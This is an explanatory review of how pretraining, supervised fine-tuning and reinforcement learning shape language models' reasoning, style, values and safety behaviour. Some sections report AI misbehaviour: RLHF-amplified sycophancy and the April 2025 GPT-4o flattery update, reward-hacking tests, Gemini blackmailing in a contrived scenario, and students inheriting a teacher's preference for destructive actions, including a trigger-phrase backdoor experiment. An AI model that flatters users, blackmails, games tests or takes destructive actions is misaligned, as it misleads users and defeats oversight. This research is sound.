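Other studies also find that a few examples of combining skills can determine whether reinforcement learning helps. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), the task was to apply four string functions in a row. Reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy, even with twice the training budget. Supervised training on combined functions reached about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could extend a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with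 three to five parts. But if supervised fine-tuning had included no combined problems, reinforcement learning made no difference, even though the model knew the separate skills.

*Select and Improve* notes that this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine functions without such examples. Abdulsalam and colleagues suggest this may be because Yuan and colleagues started from a large pretrained model, which may already have learned something about combining operations from its pretraining text. The model would then have sometimes succeeded, as Gemma did, and training could have rewarded those successes.

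### Borrowing a trained model's choices

If reinforcement learning mainly improves steps, it should be possible to find where in an answer its effect matters. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for these places by changing how the base model writes its answers, without training it. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO, whose pass@1 on 120 AIME problems was 19.3%, compared with 10.0% for the base model.

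In the main experiment, both models predicted the next token of the same unfinished answer. The base model wrote the answer as usual, except that the trained model supplied the token wherever their top choices differed. These substitutions made up about 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from training. Because the base model continued from each substituted token, the substitutions also affected much of the text that followed, and the answers became almost twice as long.

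The trained model nearly always began with "Alright". Making the base model begin with the same word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which achieved about a third of the gain from training. Presumably the word led the base model to continue in a style of reasoning it had already learned. More than half of the gain came from the later tokens.

These later choices were hard to imitate with simple rules. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where the trained model tended to, the base model's accuracy fell to 4.5%. Opening with "Alright" and then using the base model's top choice wherever the two models disagreed gave an accuracy of only 14.7%.

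Another experiment sampled the base model's answers in proportion to their original probability raised to the fourth power. This method, called power sampling, favours answers that were already likely. It improved accuracy on an easier maths test but gave no consistent benefit on the AIME. So reinforcement learning had done more than make the base model's most likely answers even more likely. The model had also learned from the rewards which less likely choices led to correct answers.

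The base model still caught up when it had enough attempts. In a larger run, pass@256 was 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one. Combining the two models raised this to 67.5%, a statistically significant improvement over the trained model but not over the base model. The combination also produced more varied answers than the trained model. This suggests that combining the models can preserve the trained model's useful choices without the narrower coverage that Yue and colleagues observed.

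Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the trained model can reach solutions that the base model can't. When the two models worked together, their answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so changing 4% of the tokens meant roughly 250 changes per answer. Most of the changes the researchers examined were small differences in wording, but if even forty of the 250 were decisions that the base model often got wrong, the calculation about the forty-step proof would apply.

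### Larger models and other rewards

Most of these experiments used small open models and short training runs. In the run that Yue and colleagues followed, the model wrote 1,024 answers per step, or about 460,000 over 450 steps. At the batch size Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2.6, the model writes that many in about 18 steps, and each answer is more than ten times as long. The shortcuts in the rewriting experiment took thousands of iterations to spread, so a short run can miss what a longer one would produce.

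The experiments also used verifiable rewards, so their results may not apply to RLHF. A reward model could in principle reward partial progress, as the judge did in the experiment by Clay and colleagues. But the human raters whose preferences train it would have to notice when a failed proof contains a useful first half. If they prefer proofs that only look more complete, RLHF will train the model to appear to make progress.

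Frontier models in 2026 have produced new mathematical proofs, but nobody has published a test of whether their base versions could produce the same proofs through sampling. Pretraining probably contributes a good deal to their reasoning, since Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing out their steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

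If a base model failed to produce one of these proofs in a million attempts, reinforcement learning could have either taught the trained model new steps or made familiar ones more reliable. To distinguish these, Qu proposes giving the base model the first part of a correct solution and measuring how often it completes the rest. If it could usually continue correctly for a few steps from any point in the proof, it already had the necessary skills, and training made it reliable enough to use them all in a row. If it always failed at the same step, however much of the preceding proof it was given, that step would be a good candidate for something training added.

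## Which route sets a chat model's style?

Supervised fine-tuning sets a chat model's basic style, and about a thousand examples can be enough. RLHF then strengthens whichever habits get higher rewards, such as long answers, bullet points and agreement with the user. Pretraining text already contains almost every style people use, so neither method has to teach the model an unfamiliar one.

Style here means an answer's length, layout, tone and stock phrases. Agreeing with the user is partly a matter of style and partly one of honesty, but raters and reward models can rate agreeable answers higher, just as they rate longer answers higher.

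### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues at Meta (2023) tested how little training a base model needs to become a good assistant. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts paired with answers, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the team wrote most of the rest. They chose varied prompts but kept the style of the answers uniform. For instance, they removed Stack Exchange answers written in the first person, and where a wikiHow page began "This article", they changed it to "The following answer".

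"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested what it called the superficial alignment hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The figure was 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also tended to beat a copy of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. In separate tests on a smaller model, training on better answers and more varied prompts improved the results, but simply adding more examples did not.

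Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured how chat training changes a model's output token by token. They had Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta trained with SFT and RLHF, answer 1,000 prompts. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and unfinished answer and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked 77.7% of these tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". The base model would usually have produced the same factual words as the chat model. Two models trained with SFT alone differed from their base models on a similarly small share of tokens.

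This comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are, because the base model always predicts the next token from the chat model's preceding words. In a 200-token answer, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three. If the base model gave each of those a 5% chance, its chance of choosing all 16 would be less than 1 in 10^20. The real odds depend heavily on the first few words, since the base model could often write the rest of a good answer by itself after an opening like "Thank you for asking! The".

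Lin and colleagues also produced the chat style without any training. Their prompt, URIAL, describes a helpful assistant and gives three example answers, written with a friendly opening, a list where it suits the question and a closing summary. OpenAI models scored the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and depth. The base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, while its official chat version averaged 4.44. The base Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33 with the prompt, slightly below its RLHF version's 4.47. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so these base models must already have been able to write in this style.

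Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, showed how easily a model can copy another's style without its content. They fine-tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time and the imitation model 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

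But the imitations were no more accurate. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 17% to 10% after imitation training, while ChatGPT scored 31%. Training on 6,000 examples that resembled the test questions raised accuracy to 22%. SFT on ChatGPT's answers could therefore improve accuracy as well as style, but improving accuracy took examples similar to the test questions. This is probably because every training conversation demonstrates ChatGPT's style, while a given fact may appear in only one.

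### Later tests of the hypothesis

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, agreed that models learn style quickly but disputed the rest of the claim. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet in side-by-side comparisons of the same answers, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. A side-by-side comparison like the one in the LIMA study can therefore favour a model for its style even when its answers are less often correct.

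Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 training examples, while reasoning mistakes kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. This supports the hypothesis for style and counts against the idea that a few examples are enough for everything. It doesn't show whether the extra examples taught new reasoning or made existing reasoning more reliable.

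The URIAL results also looked weaker on a harder test. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) used MT-Bench, which scores a model's answers to a question and a follow-up, each out of 10.

| Model | First question | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model with URIAL | 7.96 | 5.04 |
| GPT-4 | 8.96 | 9.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base model, no examples | 6.25 | 5.17 |
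| The same with URIAL | 6.95 | 5.31 |
| The same with two-turn examples | 7.31 | 6.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B chat version | 8.27 | 7.73 |

URIAL's examples contain only single questions, and adding follow-ups to them closed part of the gap. The prompt seems to work mainly by showing what an answer looks like. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the questions and kept only the answers, Mistral 7B's score on first questions fell only from 6.99 to 6.94. When they paired each question with an answer from an unrelated category, the score fell to 4.13.

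They also found that a base model can follow instructions reasonably well with no examples if it always picks its most likely next token and avoids repetition. More random sampling made it much worse but barely affected the chat version. So the base model could already produce the chat style, and fine-tuning made it do so much more dependably.

Another test restricts which part of the model can change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that adjusting only the final step, where a model turns its internal activity into words, made a base model's output safer and less toxic. The adjusted model still fell short of the aligned model on grade-school maths and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

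Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason to define "superficial" by the layer that changes. They define it by the amount of information that someone has to add. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the complexity is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\},$$

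the length in bits of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target using the model. A program can contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of weight changes, all in compressed form. In these terms, the hypothesis claims that many tasks that would need a very long program without the model need only a short one with it.

The shortest program can't be computed, but any program that works gives an upper limit on its length. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) brought the 32-billion-parameter base model Olmo3 to 72.2% on grade-school maths. No base model in the study had scored above 29.6% without help. Reaching the best possible score took far longer programs. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo3 needed about 5 million bits for maths and 25 million for following precise instructions. After its developers post-trained it, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made almost no difference,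 though the post-training data had included examples from both tests.

Neither a short program nor a small KL divergence proves that sampling could have found the same behaviour, because an answer with a probability of one in a billion takes only about 30 bits to specify.

In models trained on maths, *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that reinforcement learning with a correctness check changed far fewer tokens than SFT did, and mostly reordered the base model's top candidates. SFT more often promoted tokens that were unlikely under the base model. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a similar pattern, and noted that SFT also changed many words unrelated to the maths. Neither study measured RLHF on conversations, but the results are what one would expect if SFT copies the whole style of the training answers, including the parts nobody meant to teach.

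The most recent test of the hypothesis, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), examined whether six base models and their chat versions could tell if German texts were written by a person or an AI. A simple classifier could distinguish the texts using the models' internal activity, but the models could not do so in their answers, and post-training made those answers worse on average. Where developers had released a checkpoint after each stage, the change happened during SFT.

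Post-training had the opposite effect when models judged whether negated statements were true. Several base models represented the truth but answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers. In both cases, post-training mostly changed how a model used information it already had, as the hypothesis predicts. But part of the change in the first case came from the early layers, so that change was less superficial than the hypothesis's name suggests.

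### What the reward favours

SFT pulls a model towards the average of its training answers, so if a third of those contain lists, roughly a third of the model's answers should too. RLHF has no such target, so if lists raise the reward score, training can continue until nearly every answer has one.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the reward improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. After RLHF using human comparisons of answers to general questions, a 7-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. Among answers of similar length, the reward rose by only 2% as much as it did overall. The figure was 53% for technical questions and 27% for conversation.

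Next they replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave its top score to answers of 156 tokens. The resulting model beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, almost as often as the one trained with the real reward model, which won 58%. The judges were OpenAI models set up to imitate human raters, and they may also have favored long answers. But length can't be the whole explanation, because taking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model gave even longer answers than training with the formula did, and these won only 48% of the time.

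Most of the bias toward longer answers came from the reward model, which had learned little about what makes an answer good beyond its length. It matched people's choices 61.5% of the time, but only 52.6% when trained on data that Singhal and colleagues had balanced so that longer answers no longer won more often.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested such habits separately by rewriting answers to add one feature at a time. Reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. The five features tested were lists, length, jargon, vagueness and flattery. On average, more of a feature correlated with higher reward model scores (0.36) but slightly lower approval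 from people (−0.12).

Flattery was a partial exception. The reward models preferred it about as often as people did, but chat models acting as judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with a chat model may therefore get a more flattering assistant.

Correcting one bias at a time can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers suppress length, training may reinforce agreement and expressed confidence instead, and that a blanket penalty on length can also remove useful information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds bold text to the features that reward models can favour for their own sake. To test newer reward models, *BiasReducer* (2026) collected real comparisons in which people had preferred the shorter and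 plainer answer.

### From a mild preference to a habit

RLHF can turn a modest preference into a nearly universal habit. Suppose people choose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time and the reward model learns exactly this preference. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a list then adds $\log(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$ to an answer's reward. By the tilting formula, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a list by $e^{0.64/\beta}$. If 20% of answers had lists before training, 47% have them afterward at $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$.

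The same calculation applies to agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of human preference data which found that people are more likely to prefer answers that match the user's views. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more willing to endorse a user's false belief. If the KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, agreement becomes more common when agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. (This is a case of a trait that rises because it covaries with reward, so it can't rise if the model never agrees to begin with.)

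With a weaker penalty, a developer who checks only the average reward can be wrong about which behavior RLHF will increase. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim half the time. Its corrections all earn 1 point. Of its agreeing answers, 98% earn nothing and 2% are charming enough to earn 3. Agreement scores far worse on average, and at $\beta = 1$ RLHF reduces it from 50% to 34%. But at $\beta = 0.5$ it rises to 55%, and at $\beta = 0.25$ to 98%, because training increasingly concentrates on the few answers with the highest scores.

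Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimisation amplifies a bias towards agreement but doesn't create it, so the bias must come from the reward. They propose subtracting from the reward a penalty for agreement just large enough to stop agreement rising above its starting level.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

A public example came in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. By 27 April it had recognised the problem and changed the system prompt to reduce it, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

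OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT to the several signals already used in reinforcement learning. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because they can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

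This explanation fits the theory well, but OpenAI presented it as an early assessment. The update changed several things at once, and OpenAI's account does not compare it with a model trained without the thumbs signal. The evidence that users liked the update is firmer. The small group who tried it before release responded well, and OpenAI went ahead although some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy. The trial relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to seek approval.

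### Where ChatGPT's goblins came from

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in its answers 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. It used them in metaphors, and the habit grew with later versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could choose for ChatGPT.

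The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. This difference alone doesn't show that training was responsible, because the personality's prompt included instructions to be playful and enjoy the world's strangeness. The same prompt might also increase goblin mentions in a model without any special training.

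OpenAI's explanation has four steps, each of which combines a measurement with an inference.

| Step | What OpenAI measured | What it inferred |
|---|---|---|
| A reward favoured the habit | The Nerdy reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it audited | The reward made the words more common under the Nerdy prompt |
| The habit spread | During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt | Training on Nerdy answers caused both increases |
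| The words entered SFT data | Many examples in GPT-5.5's SFT data contained them | Earlier models had written such examples |
| A later model acquired the habit | GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, though it never had a Nerdy setting | The SFT data strengthened the habit |

The first step is the best supported. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. The answers could still have differed in other ways. If those with goblins were also funnier, they may have scored higher because of the jokes. Either way, training would make goblins more common. OpenAI doesn't say whether human ratings went into this reward, so the case is evidence about selection by reward in general, but not necessarily about what people like.

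Shared weights are the natural explanation for the second step. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so selection can't have acted directly on the other answers. Suppose training on Nerdy answers adds the same amount $\delta$ to the model's raw score for "goblin" whatever the prompt. For a rare word, this multiplies the probability by about $e^\delta$ under every prompt. With $\delta = 0.7$, a 1% chance under the Nerdy prompt would rise to 2%, and a 0.01% chance elsewhere would rise to 0.02%. The word would still be far more common under the Nerdy prompt, but the proportional increase would be the same, which is roughly what OpenAI observed.

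Another reward could have produced a similar pattern if it slightly favoured the words in ordinary answers, although the Nerdy reward was the one that stood out in the audit. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would directly test whether goblins still became more common in ordinary answers. OpenAI describes no such run and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer.

The last two steps involve a different kind of training, SFT, which trains the next model on every word of the earlier model's answers. The next model can therefore learn to mention goblins even if no reward favours them at that point, as long as they appear in answers that somebody kept for another reason. When OpenAI searched the data, it also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

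The SFT data's contribution to GPT-5.5's habit is uncertain. OpenAI began training the model before discovering the cause, so the reward that favoured creatures may also have been active during its reinforcement learning. Training the same model with and without the affected examples would show how much the data and the reward each contributed. For future models, OpenAI instead dropped the reward and filtered the creature words out of the training data.

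It was too late to do either for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). The instruction hides the habit but doesn't remove it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction for users who want the goblin references back.

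## Which training stage sets a chat model's values and safety behaviour?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) sets most of a chat model's values and safety behaviour, at least in the few models that researchers have compared stage by stage. Reinforcement learning can change them too, if its reward depends on them. But developers often use SFT answers generated by a model that has already gone through reinforcement learning, so some of what SFT seems to add may have come from that model's reinforcement learning.

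Here, a model's values are what it favours when a question has no purely factual answer. Its safety behaviour includes whether it refuses harmful requests, deceives people or cheats at a task.

### Gemini without reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*. The team took pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and trained them on Gemini's usual SFT data. It then used four groups of tests to compare them with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

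| Test | What the model had to do | What the team measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment dilemmas | Respond to a single prompt that poses a dilemma, adapted from the auditing tool Petri | How often it made the wrong choice, and how often it noticed that it was in a test |
| Safety | Answer harmful requests, and harmless ones that look harmful | Unsafe answers to the first kind and refusals of the second |
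| Reward hacking | Make a program faster, as judged by a timing script that it could not edit | How often it cheated |
| User prompts | Answer 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from the free tier of Google's AI Studio | How often its reasoning or answers showed various unwanted behaviours |

The SFT-only models scored very close to the production models throughout, though the team had expected the later stages to matter more. The team concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, and it now plans to work on Gemini's safety at the SFT stage. It also warned against assuming the same of other model families, or even of future versions of Gemini.

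The experiment doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since every model in the comparison had both. It could also miss a change in a rare behaviour. Suppose reinforcement learning doubled the rate of some bad behaviour from 1 in 10,000 answers to 2 in 10,000. Among 50,000 answers, the number of cases would rise from five to ten. If the automated rater also wrongly flagged 1% of answers, each model would get about 500 false alarms, and that number would vary by about 22 by chance, which would hide the five extra cases. The 1% is only an illustration, but the team says that many of the flags on user prompts are probably false.

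A close match also shows only that Google's reinforcement learning did not change these behaviours. If it mostly rewarded working code and correct answers, for instance, there may have been little reason for refusals to change.

### Political stances in small open models

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, had already found a similar pattern in small open models, whose values they could measure repeatedly during training. They defined a model's value on a topic by the stances it takes when people ask about it. One of their questions was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" For a topic $T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, the value is

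$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big], \qquad s \in \{\text{support}, \text{neutral}, \text{oppose}\},$$

the average probability of each stance over questions $x$ and answers $y$. They used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, which they adapted from the PRISM dataset. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. When two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements, they agreed with 92%.

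This definition of values is narrow, since a model's opinion on abortion reveals little about whether it would cheat at a coding task. Its advantage is that training can push such opinions in either direction, and the researchers can easily see which.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two popular SFT datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, while Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, training the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised its average probability of taking a neutral stance by 38 percentage points. This probability got close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral stance by only 1 point and that of a supportive stance by 15.

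The datasets differ in the same way. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat were neutral, while 67% in Alpaca were supportive. The people who assembled these datasets wanted models to follow instructions, and probably didn't consider what the data would teach models about immigration. The models still learned the stances in the data, because SFT trains on every word of an answer, including any opinion in it.

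### Why preference training changed less

Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the SFT models on two common sets of human and AI preferences, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They used PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that doesn't use the starting model as a baseline and changes the model little once the preferred answer is ahead by a set margin. They concluded that preference training causes "minimal to no value drift". The table shows how many percentage points the average probability of a supportive stance changed by after training on UltraFeedback.

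| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

These numbers don't fully support that conclusion. PPO and SimPO shifted stances on climate change by more than the 15 points by which Alpaca increased support on immigration. DPO's small numbers are also a little misleading, because it reduced neutrality by 10 to 13 points on each topic, and on immigration and climate change nearly all of that became opposition. Preference training did change the models' stances, though less than WildChat did.

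Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets, which usually take much the same stance and differ mainly in length, tone and wording. A reward model trained on such pairs learns little about which stance to score higher, so training on its scores will mostly change the style.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. One set of training runs used the supportive answers as the preferred ones, and the other used the opposing answers. With supportive answers preferred, DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. With opposing answers preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, which did not become its main stance.

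Bhatia and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to DPO pushing harder on answers that are already likely under the starting model. But at the start of training, DPO pushes the logit of a preferred answer equally hard however rare the answer is. An equal push may be enough to explain the result, because the same increase in log-odds raises a rare stance by fewer percentage points than a common one. Adding 2 to the log-odds of a stance takes it from 40% to 83%, but from 5% to only 28%.

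PPO barely moved the model in either direction. Support changed by 0 points when supportive answers were preferred and fell by 2 when opposing ones were. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty, and the model's stances changed more when they weakened it. The small effect is probably due more to their settings than to RLHF itself. By the tilting formula, two extra points of reward should multiply a stance's odds by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is about 55 at $\beta = 0.5$. So either the penalty was much heavier than $\beta = 0.5$, or the reward model had hardly learned to distinguish supportive from opposing answers, or training stopped well short of its optimum.

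The comparison with DPO is also uneven because DPO trained the model directly on Qwen's opinionated answers, while PPO used only the model's own answers, few of which opposed immigration. But this can't fully explain why PPO failed to increase opposition, since it also failed to increase support when the model was already giving some supportive answers.

### Changing who writes the answers

If SFT gives a model a bad trait, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that show the trait and delete them. In a follow-up post, the Google DeepMind team reports that this works surprisingly poorly, and investigates why. It studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT:

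- Date confusion: when asked to summarise documents from 2026, the model doubts that it really is 2026.
- Blackmail: in a highly contrived scenario, the model takes an opportunity to blackmail someone.
- Negative emotion: the model expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

The team randomly picked 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and paired the same prompts with four different sets of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set. The fourth was Olmo's original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The team then trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

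Date confusion and blackmail persisted when the model trained on Gemini's answers, but not when it trained on other models' answers. All four versions had the same base model and prompts, so the difference must have come from the answers. The trained versions doubted the date less often than the models that supplied their answers, but blackmailed more often.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's SFT prompts with Olmo's. The source of the answers then made little difference. One explanation the team considers is that some of Gemini's prompts lead the teacher model to write frustrated answers. Pretraining also seemed to matter, since Olmo's base model showed less negative emotion than Gemini's after training on the same data.

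The team then changed the answers to only some of the prompts. For date confusion, it used the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, it used the 540 where either answer involved role-play. The pattern was the same for each trait.

| Answers to the small subset | Answers to all other prompts | Did the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
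| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Yes |
| None, prompts dropped | Olmo's | No |

So replacing about 5% to 7% of the answers could add or remove a trait, but deleting the same examples had almost no effect.

This makes sense because deleting an example removes some of the training towards the trait but doesn't teach the model a different behaviour. A model trained without the date examples still has to respond when a user gives it a document from 2026. It generalises from the other 9,266 answers, all written by Gemini, which may contain milder signs of the same habit. Keeping the date examples but using Olmo's answers gives it hundreds of examples of another model dealing with dates.

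A few examples can be enough to add a trait. Blackmail increased even when the team gave the model Gemini's answers to only 89 prompts from a safety dataset called WildGuardMix, less than 1% of the total, and Olmo's answers to the rest. When the team mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose steadily with Gemini's share, while a smaller share seemed enough to increase blackmail.

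The team suspects that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that the student model picks up this broader tendency. If so, the blackmail score may partly measure how readily a model plays along with an unlikely story. The comparison with Olmo has another weakness, because Olmo rarely recognised the opportunity to blackmail anyone. Its low score probably reflects limited ability rather than good values.

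Injecting values may mean something different from injecting facts. Gemini 3 Flash's pretraining text surely included stories about blackmail, so its base version could probably write one. The teacher's answers made the student more likely to act on the idea of blackmail as an assistant, but they didn't need to supply that idea.

### Traits that survive a filter

The Google DeepMind team considers several possible reasons why filtering fails. The filter may miss mild examples of the trait, or the model may infer from all the answers together what kind of assistant would have written them, an idea called the persona selection model. The team's experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

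Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. This works best when the teacher and student started from the same weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same weights, so the team counts its results as evidence against this explanation. That evidence isn't decisive, since *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) describes transfer between different model families as noisier but still possible. It also reports that hidden traits become easier to detect in the student as the amount of teacher-written data grows. A small trial run could therefore miss a trait that appears when the developer trains on the full dataset.

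*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested filtering on AI agents, using a teacher that preferred destructive actions such as deleting files. After a keyword filter removed the obvious cases, a language model checked the remaining 1,200 records of the teacher's work and found only one more to remove. Three students trained on the rest still acquired the preference, at an average rate of 41.8%, compared with 35.5% before the second check. The increase is probably noise, because removing that single record changed one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%.

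However, students didn't inherit the behaviour of a teacher trained to be destructive only after a trigger phrase. Only half of that teacher's training examples showed destructive behaviour, so its preference may have been too weak to pass on.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

The main evidence that reinforcement learning can set values comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They had a language model write realistic conversations that each tested a trait in one of 12 subject areas, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, which determined the reward.

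These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and the rest was OpenAI's standard mixture. The baseline model had the same starting point and used the same amount of computing, but trained only on the standard mixture. In one test conversation, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, says they don't need a doctor and just want some calm films to watch. The baseline model lists some films. The model trained on beneficial traits also suggests films, but first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist about reducing the dose gradually.

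On new conversations of the same type, the trained model scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues then used 53 other evaluations that were not built from the training conversations, covering deception, reward hacking, harmful advice and other problems. The trained model did better on 44 of them, and the mean gain was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30, and the model did significantly worse on 3.

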